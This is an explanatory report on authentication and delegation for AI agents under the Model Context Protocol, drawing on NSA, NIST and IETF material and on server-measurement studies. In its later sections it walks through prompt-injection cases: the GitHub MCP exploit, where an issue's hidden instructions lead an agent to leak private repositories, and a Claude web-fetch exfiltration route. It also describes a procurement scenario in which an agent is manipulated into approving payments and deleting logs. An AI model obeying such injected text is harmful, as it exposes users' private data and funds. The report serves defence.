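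*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) argues that the July changes introduce no fundamentally new ideas and apply practices that OAuth deployments have used for years. This makes the design reassuring, because companies already know how to operate these checks. It also means that MCP lacked some well-known protections for more than a year after it adopted OAuth.

### Why authorization can be both prescribed and optional

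MCP makes authorization optional, as the NSA's May 2026 guidance notes. Remote servers that support it "should" follow the specification's detailed OAuth rules. Local servers that communicate directly with a program on the same computer should not follow these rules and instead take their credentials from settings on that computer.

A remote MCP server that accepts requests from anyone complies with the protocol. This is reasonable for a server that only reports the weather, but the NSA warns that someone may deploy such a server without restrictions and later repurpose it to handle sensitive information, such as data about the people at a location. MCP does not make authorization compulsory when this happens.

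The MCP specification requires a server to check a token's audience, but this matters only if the server asks for tokens at all. According to the NSA, many implementations omit authentication entirely, and those that include it often don't distinguish between permission to read data and permission to change it. Buyers therefore can't assume that a product that "supports MCP" checks who is calling.

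### What the July revision did about the NSA's criticisms

The July revision left authorization optional, so the NSA's most basic criticism stands. Its other criticisms of access control fared differently.

**Sessions.** The NSA objected that MCP didn't define how to link a session to an identity, and warned that an attacker who hijacked a session could impersonate the client. The July revision removed sessions, so the protocol no longer has a session ID to steal. Even before that, a session ID alone should not have been enough on servers that used authorization, because earlier revisions also required a token with every request.

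Some servers still need to remember things between requests. They can issue their own identifiers, such as a basket ID, which the model sends back with later calls. The protocol doesn't link the basket to a user, so each developer has to do that. The revision fixed the old weakness in the protocol, but a smaller version of it returns if a developer looks up a basket without checking whose token came with the request.

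**Rotation and expiry.** The November 2025 Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification required authorization servers to rotate refresh tokens for public clients and MCP servers to reject expired tokens. The March 2025 version only recommended rotation. The NSA cites the November version, so its statement that the core specification "does not mandate any requirement for lifecycle management" of tokens was already too strong in May.

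The July revision kept those rules. It also explained how clients should request refresh tokens and required clients to keep those tokens confidential. Short lifetimes for access tokens are still only recommended, and the rotation rule doesn't cover clients that can keep a secret, such as a web service on its developer's own machines.

The NSA's criticism about revocation still fully applies, because the July authorization rules don't require anyone to provide a way to cancel an access token before it expires. If a thief copies the assistant's token, the MCP server can't distinguish the thief from the assistant, since the token is still a bearer token. The user then depends on whatever revocation method the airline's authorization server offers.

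**Roles.** The NSA also wanted clients and servers to exchange role-based permissions when they connect. For example, an airline might let a travel agent change any client's booking but let a customer change only their own. The July revision added no such exchange, and it removed the opening handshake where one might have taken place. Scopes provide some of this control, because a server can require one scope for searching and another for booking, but each developer has to define and enforce them.

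The NSA recommended signing MCP messages and adding expiry times and other protections against replay, in which an attacker resends a genuine message. The July changelog includes none of these measures. MCP still relies on the encrypted connection, which protects a message in transit but leaves no proof afterwards of who wrote it.

Duplicate messages can also occur without an attacker. The NSA pointed out that MCP doesn't ensure that repeating an operation is harmless. Under the July rules, a client that loses its connection while waiting for a result must resend the request with a new ID. If the airline had already completed the booking when the connection failed, the second request could buy another ticket unless the airline's server recognises the duplicate.

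The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol have moved its next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, according to the protocol's roadmap. In late November 2026, the protocol's list of changes since July contained only one that affected authorization, an update to a newer draft of the standard for Client ID Metadata Documents.

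## Whose authority does an agent carry?

The airline can use a valid token to identify the account and program a request comes from, but not to determine whose wishes the assistant is carrying out.

A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority counts in deciding whether an action is allowed. Delegation passes some of one principal's authority to another. According to Surapani and colleagues, the right principal must have authorised each call an agent makes.

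People usually delegate to agents without spelling out the limits. "Book me a week in Tokyo" gives a goal, but no maximum price, number of tickets or rule about involving other agents, so the model fills these in. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization envelope" for a record of such limits that a machine could check. It would list the permitted operations, objects and recipients, the time window, and how far the agent may pass on its authority.

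Ordinary OAuth scopes capture few of the details in a user's request. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a client ask for permission for one specific transaction, but something still has to translate the user's words into the details of that transaction. If a model does this, a manipulated prompt can lead it to ask for broader permission than the user intended.

### Three ways to give an agent access

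The quickest way to give an agent authority is to let it use the user's login. The user hands over a password, or runs the agent under their own account on their own computer. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US standards agency, describes both habits as common. The service can't distinguish the agent from the user, so its records can't show which actions were the agent's. The agent can also do everything the user can, whether or not the task needs it.

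**A shared service account** belongs to a program instead of a person. Companies have long used such accounts for stable programs with predictable jobs such as nightly backups. With one, an agent doesn't need anybody's password, and the records show that a program acted. But if a department sends all its requests through one account, the service can't identify the employee behind each request. The account also needs enough access to serve everyone in the department, so a junior employee's agent might fetch a file that only the finance team should read.

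With **an identity of its own**, an agent can identify itself and name the user it acts for. NIST recommends this arrangement, with the agent's credentials and permissions tied to the person or system operating it. A service can then check both the user's permissions and the agent's. For example, an airline might let a user cancel bookings but not let the user's assistant do so.

| Arrangement | Who the service sees | What limits the agent | What remains unknown |
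|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | The user | The user's full permissions | Whether the user or the agent acted |
| Shared service account | A program | The combined needs of everyone it serves | Which user the agent acted for |
| Own identity, acting for a named user | The agent and the user | The agent's permissions and the user's delegation | Whether the user wanted this action |

The OAuth sign-in already comes close to the third arrangement, because the token belongs to the user's account and the client ID identifies the travel assistant. But the airline has to support OAuth. If it offers only a password page, a user who wants an agent to book flights has to share their password.

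NIST considers consumer services harder to fix than company systems because a business has little or no control over the agents its customers use. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is working on credentials for agents that link to a user's identity, but NIST describes this work as early. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easier one.

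### Five principals behind one booking

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorization and organised them around a "principal hierarchy" with five layers. In the travel example, these are:

- **User:** the traveller, whose request is the source of legitimate authority for everything that follows
- **Operator:** the company that runs the assistant, chooses its model and tools, and sets its policies
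- **Orchestrating agent:** the assistant itself, which breaks the task into steps
- **Sub-agent:** a specialised agent that the assistant starts to book the flight
- **Tool endpoint:** the airline's booking tool, which carries out the purchase

The user and the operator can each block what the other would allow. For example, a traveller may ask for something the operator's policy forbids, or an operator may connect tools that a particular traveller has no right to use.

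The hierarchy ranks only authority, and Surapani and colleagues track the path of information separately. A hotel site, for example, has no authority over the traveller's money, but its text still reaches a model that can spend that money. The layers also simplify real systems, where several agents may delegate to one another and their work may branch and merge.

Here is one delegation with invented limits:

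| Principal | Authority for this trip |
|---|---|
| User | Everything the airline account allows |
| Operator | Search for and book flights up to €2,000, with no changes to the account |
| Orchestrating agent | Search for flights, and book one return trip to Tokyo for this traveller today, up to €1,200 |
| Sub-agent | Book the chosen flight once, at the quoted €940, within ten minutes |
| Tool endpoint | Carry out that single booking |

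Security engineers call this narrowing of authority "attenuation." Even if a hostile message tells the sub-agent to change the account's email address or buy a second ticket, it has no authority to do so. Attenuation limits the damage from a bad decision but doesn't improve the decision itself. If something misled the orchestrating agent while it was comparing fares, the sub-agent will book the wrong flight as instructed.

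One way to implement this is with macaroons, tokens to which a holder can add restrictions before passing them on. The orchestrating agent could add the flight number, the price and a time limit. But the airline's server must be able to interpret those restrictions, and airlines, hotels and visa services have no common vocabulary for them.

Without such a mechanism, authority can grow as agents pass a task along. The orchestrating agent summarises the task, so the sub-agent gets only part of the context. The sub-agent calls the tool with a credential that identifies the running program but not the user. Surapani and colleagues call this the transitive delegation problem. In the Tokyo example, the airline would receive an authenticated request with no link to the limits the traveller set.

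An agent's authority can also outlast the task it was granted for. A token may still be valid after the assistant has booked the flight, or after the traveller has cancelled the trip. An expiry time doesn't solve this, because it depends on the token's age and not on whether the task is still under way.

### What a token naming both user and agent records

OAuth token exchange, a standard published in 2020, lets a program trade one token for another. The new token can name the user as its subject and the agent as its actor. If that agent hands the work to another, the new token can keep the earlier agent in a nested field. But the standard requires services to base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information, so recording them doesn't by itself enforce the limits set along the way.

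Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, apply token exchange to requests that cross from one organisation to another. Their grant is a signed statement that a client trades for an access token. Suppose an employee uses the travel assistant for a business trip, and the employer's sign-in service issues the grant. Besides the issuer, audience and expiry, it can contain these fields, shown here with invented values:

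| Field | Example | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | employee-4821 | The user |
| `client_id` | travel-assistant | The program that will act for the user at the airline |
| `jti` | 7f3a-92c1 | A unique number for this grant |
| `scope` (optional) | flights:search bookings:create | The general permissions |
| `authorization_details` (optional) | One return trip to Tokyo, up to €1,200 | Structured limits on what the program may do |

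An airline that gets this grant can record that the assistant acted for employee 4821, which neither a borrowed login nor a shared account would show. However, the client ID identifies only a program registered with the airline's authorization server, not the running copy of that program or the sub-agent that picked the flight. The grant also doesn't contain the employee's original request. The optional details come closest to the authorization envelope, but their reliability depends on the process that fills them in.

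### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler ran on a shared computer and had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

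The operating system's check worked as designed, because the compiler was allowed to write there. The compiler held both its own authority and the user's, and couldn't specify which one it was using for which file. A program is called a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority for them.

AI agents are prone to the same failure, but Surapani and colleagues point to three differences from Hardy's compiler. A model's decisions depend on wording and vary between runs, the agent's authority comes from several principals instead of two, and the improper request may arrive inside an email or web page that the agent was only supposed to read.

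In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify the caller's identity, but it can't detect that an outsider's email prompted the call.

Hardy proposed a remedy called a capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and grants permission to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the output file. Typing the name of the billing file would achieve nothing, since the user had no capability for it. Surapani and colleagues note that this removes the failure by design, because it leaves no spare authority for an outsider to use. None of the agent frameworks they reviewed enforces it all the way from the user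 to the tool. People who say "sort out my invoices" also don't hand over a reference to each invoice and account, so something would have to work out which references the request implies.

### The procurement agent

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners applies the idea to purchasing in an invented scenario. An organisation deploys an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the first agent's output and trust its actions.

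An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses. The attacker uses carefully written requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each action.

The agent in this scenario had far more access than it needed, and it used that access for someone who had no right to it. Narrower permissions would fix the first fault and reduce the harm from the second. But an agent that approves payments needs some authority to approve them, and an attacker can still get it to misuse that authority.

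The procurement agent already had a trusted identity, which is why the logs looked normal, but that identity did not prevent the attack. The payment system also needed to identify the employee who had requested each purchase, and to reject the purchase if no such employee existed or if that person lacked the authority.

The same guidance describes a simpler case that involves no hacking. An organisation gives an agent write access across company devices so that it can install security updates. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. If the request to delete the logs had carried the insider's identity as well as the agent's, the system storing the logs could have refused it.

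### Separate cryptographic identities

The guidance recommends that developers make each agent a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. Organisations should keep a registry of approved agents and refuse any agent or key that isn't in it. An agent should supply fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before each privileged call. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges, and any delegation should have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

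Keys improve on bearer tokens because an agent can prove that it holds a private key without sending it, so a thief who copies a message doesn't get the key needed to impersonate the agent. OAuth has an extension for this, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which ties a token to a key held by the client. NIST says it can prevent many kinds of token theft.

A key proves only which agent is acting. It doesn't show whose request the agent is following or whether the agent is trustworthy. An agent's abilities can also change while its key stays the same. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email or payments. They recommend a new approval whenever an agent's tools change.

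Crossing company boundaries is harder still. The airline may be able to verify a signature from the assistant's operator but have no reason to trust the operator's description of the assistant. Verifiable credentials, signed claims that a program can present to different organisations, could carry such descriptions. Organisations would still have to agree on who may issue the credentials and what each claim allows.

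### Short-lived workload credentials

Cloud engineers call a running program a workload, and they already have ways to identify millions of workloads. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating agents the same way. Each agent would get exactly one identifier and a short-lived credential that is linked to a cryptographic key and renewed automatically by software. SPIFFE, a widely deployed framework for workload identity, already does this for other programs.

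A new agent has no credential to renew automatically, so it must get its first one another way. In this design, a provisioning service examines evidence about the agent and its surroundings, such as which platform started it or whether anyone has altered its software. If the evidence satisfies the organisation's policy, the service issues a credential. This is easiest when the organisation controls the machines, and much harder when an assistant runs on a stranger's laptop.

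The proposal also bars the language model from accessing any credentials, so that prompt injection can't make it reveal them. The program around the model holds the credentials and attaches them to calls. An attacker who can influence which calls the model makes can still misuse the credentials without seeing them.

A workload credential also contains no information about the user. Kasselman and colleagues therefore combine the credential with OAuth, through which the user delegates authority to the agent. They want services to consider the user's identity in access decisions and record it in their logs.

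### Sign-in managed by an employer

With the ordinary MCP sign-in, each employee in a company connects to each server separately. Administrators can't control these connections centrally, and an employee can accidentally connect a personal account to a work tool. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (18 June 2026) announced that an extension meant to solve these problems was stable. The extension gives control of the connections to the company's identity provider, the service employees already use to sign in to their work applications.

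For the business trip, it works like this:

1. An administrator enables the airline's MCP server for certain groups of employees.
2. An employee signs in to the travel assistant with their usual work account.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy and signs a short-lived grant of the kind that Parecki and colleagues specify. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* sums up its meaning: this user, through this client, may reach this MCP server.
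4. The assistant sends the grant to the airline's authorization server. According to Anthropic, the server verifies the signature and then checks fields that include the audience, client ID, expiry and unique number.
5. The server returns an access token, which the assistant attaches to its calls.

At launch, Okta was the only supported identity provider. Anthropic's Claude products and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code supported the extension as clients, and seven server providers had adopted it, including Atlassian, Figma and Linear.

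The employee never sees a consent page for the airline. This removes a tedious step that many people click through, and it prevents mix-ups with personal accounts. But a careful employee can no longer use that page to learn what the assistant can access.

Access follows the employee's groups and roles, which describe a whole job rather than a single task. When a finance manager asks for a summary of one invoice, the assistant may get all the access a finance manager needs for the job. The extension determines whether this employee may use this server through this assistant, but not whether the employee wanted a particular payment. The access token in Anthropic's description is also still a bearer token.

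### What NIST and the IETF have finished

NIST has not yet published a guide to agent identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues outlined a possible demonstration project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). They asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation, and how to limit an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

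The project would begin with agents inside companies and might cover agents from untrusted outside sources later. At first, it would therefore be of little use to an airline whose customers bring their own AI assistants.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a NIST talk on 10 November, which still called the demonstration project "planned". The project's undated web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), lists its status as "Soliciting Comments" and invites feedback on a rolling basis. NCCoE has also released a summary of the responses.

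The IETF has received many proposals but produced few results. According to the minutes of a June meeting of its OAuth group (IETF, 2026), a participant had asked Claude to find drafts about agents and delegation, and it found 32 from the previous six months, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation alone. The minutes include the complaint that there is "too much for one person to read". A proposed charter in the IETF's *WG Review* would add agents acting for users to the group's work, including agents that operate across several organisations.

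The individual drafts have different standing:

- The OAuth group has adopted the grant by Parecki and colleagues, but it remains a draft. Drafts last six months at most unless the authors replace them, and the May version had an expiry date of 22 November 2026. MCP's "stable" extension therefore depends on a specification that could still change.
- The workload proposal by Kasselman and colleagues is an individual submission dated 6 July, with no formal standing as a standard. Its authors work for companies that include OpenAI, AWS and Okta.
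- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combine several OAuth extensions to record a user's consent and carry authority through a chain of agents. This is also an individual submission from July.
- A separate IETF group is developing credentials for workloads. IETF notes from its July meeting say that the credential format needed cleaning up and that the group hoped to finish before the November meeting.

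### Extend existing identity systems or build new ones?

Kasselman and colleagues argue for extending existing mechanisms. They say that many developers are unknowingly reinventing them, which wastes effort and produces systems that can't work together. NIST's post adds that the most common mistakes with agents are decades old: shared passwords, long-lived keys and overly broad permissions. Remedies for all of these already exist. Many organisations seem to agree, at least in part. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which summarises responses to a separate NIST inquiry, reports a consensus that the agency's existing identity guidelines are the foundation but incomplete for agents.

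Others think the foundation is wrong. Aegis Labs (2026) told NIST that agents are neither people nor service accounts, and that this third class of actor needs its own authorization model. In an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Artis objects to forcing agents into a system built for a different kind of program, because agents are unpredictable and often short-lived, and their needs become clear only as they run. One reader made a similar point in a comment on NIST's post, writing that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access.

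Both sides have something to promote. Aegis Labs and Artis have each published their own design, and several people who wrote the IETF drafts work for companies that sell identity products.

The critics are right that no one granting a permission at the start can anticipate everything an agent will do with it. But a new category of identity wouldn't fix that. The procurement agent would have misused its access whatever kind of identity it had, because the payment system had no information about whose purchase it was approving. Surapani and colleagues say what's missing is a widely adopted vocabulary for tasks and chains of delegation, in a form that services can enforce. Such a vocabulary could be added to OAuth, and the existing fixes for shared passwords and static keys can be applied in the meantime. The case for replacing today's identity systems would be stronger if its supporters could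 point to a failure that an extended version of them couldn't prevent.

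## How often are these checks missing on live servers?

MCP allows a server to accept requests from anyone, and a study of nearly 8,000 live servers found that about two in five do. Other researchers have reported figures from 9% to 92% for what sounds like the same problem, mostly because they found servers in different places and defined failure differently.

### Servers that ask for no credentials

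Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched for text typical of MCP on FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines and services on the internet. They found 28,715 candidate addresses, sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection, and kept the 7,973 that replied as an MCP server would. They checked 100 of these by hand, and all but one were MCP servers.

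| What the server asked for | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth sign-in | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A static key is a fixed string that the operator hands out in advance. Like a bearer token, it works for whoever holds it.

Most of the open servers probably had little to steal. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of them and found mainly tests and demonstrations. One, however, was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, which had gone online without any authentication. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. An ordinary sign-in would have prevented this. The researchers reported the problem, and it was listed in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. They don't give the size of their sample, so we can't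 calculate a rate from this case.

### Flaws in the sign-in itself

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well servers had implemented OAuth, but could do so for only 119 of the 2,428 that used it, or about 5%. They started with the 1,118 that advertised Dynamic Client Registration, because registering by hand with the others would have taken too long. They then removed 387 duplicates, 316 servers behind strict company access controls, 207 that failed to connect or run, and some smaller groups.

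The researchers tested the remaining 119 servers by signing in with their own accounts, recording the traffic and trying altered requests. Their software raised 379 alerts. They checked each one by hand, confirming 325 flaws and rejecting 54 alerts as false. Every server had at least one flaw, and 39 had flaws in three or more of the four categories.

| Category | Servers affected | Most common flaw |
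|---|---|---|
| Dynamic client registration | 115 (96.6%) | Letting an anonymous stranger register any redirect address (114) |
| Clients on users' own machines, which can't keep a secret | 102 (85.7%) | Accepting sign-ins without proper PKCE (81) |
| Common OAuth mistakes | 34 (28.6%) | Checking redirect addresses too loosely (28) |
| Delegated authorization, where the MCP server signs in to a further service | 18 (15.1%) | Requiring PKCE from the client but not using it with the further service (12) |

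The paper's counts for individual flaws add up to 335, ten more than its stated total, so one of the two is wrong. The counts of affected servers don't depend on that total.

The 96.6% figure applies only to servers that offer dynamic registration, since all 119 servers were sampled for that reason. Dynamic registration is meant to let unknown programs register, and the danger comes from letting them choose any redirect address. Even then, an attacker has to persuade a user to open a link and approve access before the one-time code is sent to the attacker's address.

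OAuth providers in general also commonly have at least one flaw. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. In that study, attempts to weaken or remove PKCE worked against 43% of the providers that supported it. The rate was higher for the MCP servers, at 68%, though the two studies used different samples and tests.

Some of the flaws let an attacker take over a user's account. The researchers did not take over any real users' accounts, and they reported the flaws to the vendors. The work led to nine CVE entries, including the one for the customer database. Seven concerned client registration.

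### Why another study found 92%

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) looked for active servers in eleven sources, including code-hosting sites, package registries, MCP marketplaces and internet scanners. In four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026, Padilla confirmed about 640 active servers and ran security tests on 414 of them. Padilla reported "authentication deficiencies" on 380 of those tested (91.8%).

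That figure counts servers without OAuth, so a server with a static key is deficient too. Padilla separately counted the servers whose tools needed no credential at all, but only in the third run. The two studies look quite different once the definitions match:

| Definition | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 69.5% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
| No credential of any kind | 40.6% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 |

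Padilla reports the higher share under the first definition and the lower share under the second. Much of the gap under the first definition comes from how the 414 servers were chosen. Padilla writes that the tests covered only servers with no authentication requirement, and servers that rejected the opening requests dropped out. This selection was bound to leave few servers with OAuth, so the 91.8% isn't representative of MCP servers in general.

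Zhou and colleagues' sample may also over-represent open servers, because they kept only servers that gave a valid MCP reply to an unknown client. They would have excluded a server that refused the connection without sending such a reply.

Where researchers look for servers affects the results as much. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, took servers from the official MCP registry and from Smithery. Of the 76 that Sohail could reach, 63 required a sign-in and seven, or 9%, were open. Smithery's hosting platform puts its own sign-in step in front of the servers it runs, and 53 of the 56 servers there required a sign-in, compared with 10 of the other 20.

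Sohail's sample is small, and developers who choose Smithery may be more careful to begin with. Sohail dates it to June 2025, which is doubtful because Kraishan's (2026) census of the official registry, *Same Name, Different Server*, found no record there from before September 2025. Still, the pattern suggests that a hosting company can protect many servers at once by making sign-in the default.

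Scans of the open internet pick up many abandoned experiments and copies. Censys's *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 services on 28 April 2026, all of which responded without a sign-in. About 43% offered exactly the same tools as at least one other service, and a single address hosted 177 of them. Censys judged that one server, which appeared to expose a company's API keys, was probably a decoy or a fabricated test.

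Censys's total passed 21,000 by 6 May. It had begun collecting this data only on 24 April, so much of the rise may reflect the scanner finding servers that already existed. Earlier scans by Knostic and Trend Micro, in *Update on Exposed MCP Servers*, had found 1,862 and 1,467 exposed servers respectively.

Of the 464 these servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were offline three days later. A percentage of all servers gives a weekend experiment the same weight as a company's customer database, so it is a poor measure of potential harm.

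### How many servers have poisoned tools?

Padilla also recorded tool poisoning on 47 of the 414 servers, or 11%. Kraishan searched the source code of 14,353 servers from the official registry for tool poisoning and found none.

Padilla's tests looked for phrases known from earlier attacks and for tool lists that changed between two requests without notice, though such a change can be an ordinary update. The paper gives no false-positive rate for these tests, and Padilla asks readers to treat the counts as estimates. Padilla also verified 68 vulnerabilities of all kinds by hand and reported them to the maintainers, including one in a document server that passed search text to its database unsafely. But the paper doesn't specify how many of the 68 involved poisoned tools, so the 47 can't be taken as a count of malicious servers.

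Demonstration servers can also inflate such a count. Censys found a server named "Complete-Malicious-MCP-Server", with tool descriptions much like those in Invariant Labs' published attack, and concluded that somebody had built it as an example.

Kraishan's count of zero shows that openly worded poisoning is rare in the official registry's published code. However, the search would have missed disguised instructions, and a live server can send descriptions that differ from its published code.

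Kraishan also checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and found that 56% were real. The share was 93% for software dependencies without a fixed version but only 17% for command injection, where a caller's input can end up running as a command. In *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, Schipper (2026) cites a July study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, ratings the researchers judged unreliable. Raw counts from an unchecked scanner are therefore a poor measure of how many servers are dangerous.

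Padilla's count of 687 tools that can run system commands without authentication is also best left aside for now. In April, Censys had counted 687 services in its "system control" category, and Padilla doesn't explain why the numbers match when the scans and the units were different. Censys inferred what servers do from the names of their tools, without running any, and found only about 90 with names that plainly meant running commands.

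Changes after approval are easier to count than poisoning. Kraishan compared the published versions of 8,900 servers and found that 40.6% had changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases, the server's remote address moved to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan says most of these moves were surely routine, but installed clients aren't notified of them. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so nobody can use it to check whether a tool's description has changed since a user approved it.

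### What scans from outside can't show

Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Padilla could examine servers inside company networks or local servers that run on a user's own computer. Company servers may be better protected because a security team looks after them, or they may be worse protected if that team relies on the firewall and doesn't require credentials from callers already inside the network. The customer database was supposed to be an internal server, and it had no protection of its own once it was reachable from outside.

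The 119 servers with OAuth aren't a random sample of the 2,428 either, because the filtering removed the 316 with strict company access controls, which were probably among the more carefully run. The result shows that faulty sign-ins are common among servers that let any client register, but we can't use it to estimate the rate for all servers with OAuth.

Sign-in requirements can also hide problems from researchers. Sohail could scan the tool descriptions of only the seven servers that didn't require sign-in, and found no problems in them. The other 63 may also have had none, but checking them required an account. Neither of the two main studies measured how often attackers had already exploited the weaknesses it found.

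### Adoption of the July 2026 revision

Zhou and colleagues published in May, and Padilla's last run was four days before the new MCP specification came out on 28 July, so their figures describe servers built for older versions. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*, cloud platforms and tool vendors announced support for the new specification within days, but servers already online have been much slower to adopt it.

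In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the same 1,000 randomly chosen servers from the official registry on 24 October and 24 November. The number that responded to the new version rose from 127 to 149. Of the 549 servers whose version was visible in November, 400 (73%) showed support only for older versions. Another 275 required authentication first, so their version remained unknown, and most of the rest were unreachable. Wang and colleagues also cite a test from about four weeks after the new version's release, which found 3 of 188 servers using it, but that test used a different sample and method.

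Even the small rise is uncertain. Of the 31 servers that newly showed support in November, 16 belonged to one domain. In October, all 16 had refused the new version's opening request and demanded authentication, so they may already have supported the new version.

A server can also support the new version without its sign-in following the July authorization rules, which Wang and colleagues didn't test. In November, at least 108 of the 149 servers that supported the new version listed their tools to a caller with no credentials. According to InfoQ (2026), Dynamic Client Registration, the source of the most common flaws among the 119, will be removed after summer 2027.

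## What can make an agent take a harmful action?

A sign-in check would have kept strangers out of the exposed customer database, but it can't stop a signed-in agent from sending a harmful request. The agent may be following instructions hidden in something it read. A tool may run part of an input as a command. Even without an attacker, the agent may finish its task by taking a shortcut that harms someone else.

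### How text turns into a tool call

The travel assistant's loop returns the result of each tool call to the model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program around the model keeps a list of messages, which begins with the agent's standing instructions and the user's request. The program adds each result to the list and sends the whole list to the model for the next step.

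Every tool result therefore becomes part of the input the model uses to write its next call. If the travel assistant fetches a hotel listing early on, that listing is usually still in the input when the model fills in the payment details.

Pirch and colleagues examined four agents that run on a user's own machine: OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, and three similar programs called IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context, even though IronClaw's developers made security a main goal and NemoClaw runs an existing agent inside a more restricted environment. An operating system, by contrast, gives each program its own memory so that one can't tamper with another. Many of these agents also have security rules in their standing instructions, but only the model interprets those rules, and text that arrives later can override them.

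Some instructions an agent finds during a task are useful, like the visa service's advice about a return ticket. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent asked to summarise an issue (an entry in a software project's list of bugs and requests). The agent reads that the issue depends on another, so it summarises both. The user didn't ask for the second summary but would probably be glad to have it. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from a harmful injection by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

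Web browsers have a similar problem because a page can load scripts from many places. But a browser can usually identify the address each script came from, and it limits what data the script can read. Agents have no equally dependable record of where an instruction came from, and no firm limit on what that instruction may affect.

### The GitHub case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) traces one such instruction from beginning to end. GitHub stores code in public or private repositories. Anyone can post an issue on a public repository or propose a change to it (a pull request). GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent do these things for a user.

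Invariant set up an account with one public repository and several private ones, and connected it to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application. The attack went like this:

1. An outsider posted an issue on the public repository. The issue contained instructions for any agent that read it.
2. The user asked the agent to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent called the tool that fetches issues, and the outsider's text entered the model's context.
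4. The model followed the instructions and called a tool to read the private repositories.
5. It then opened a pull request on the public repository and included what it had found.

Anyone could read the pull request, which revealed the names of private projects, the demonstration user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

This was possible because the agent had access to every repository in the account. Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server could reach the private data because it worked on the user's account. The NSA describes the user's grant as blanket access, which could let the tools read and write across both public and private repositories. To look at the open issues, the agent only needed to read one public repository. If its token had been limited to that repository, the model might still have followed the outsider's instructions, but it would have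 had no private data to leak.

The NSA's sheet attributes the case to "malicious or compromised tools", but Invariant, in its first-hand account, stresses that the tools were genuine and that GitHub's server code had no flaw to repair. This makes the case different from a poisoned tool description. A company could install only reviewed tools from known publishers and still be exposed, because one of those tools fetches text that strangers wrote.

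By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, and someone who only wanted to look at the open issues might well have questioned a request to read a private repository. But Invariant notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

Three months later, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This blocks one of the most damaging kinds of leak, but it probably wouldn't have caught this leak, because a salary or a plan to move abroad doesn't look like a credential.

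An agent can leak data even without permission to publish anything. In a July blog post, Willison (2026) explains why ordinary Claude chats carry a similar risk. Claude can draw on memories of earlier conversations, and it has a tool that fetches web pages. Hostile instructions on a page can lead Claude to put private data in the address of the next page it requests, which sends the data to whoever runs that site. Anthropic had restricted which addresses the tool could visit, but the researcher Ayush Paul found a gap in the restriction. Because the tool only reads pages, a user deciding which permissions to worry about could easily have overlooked it.

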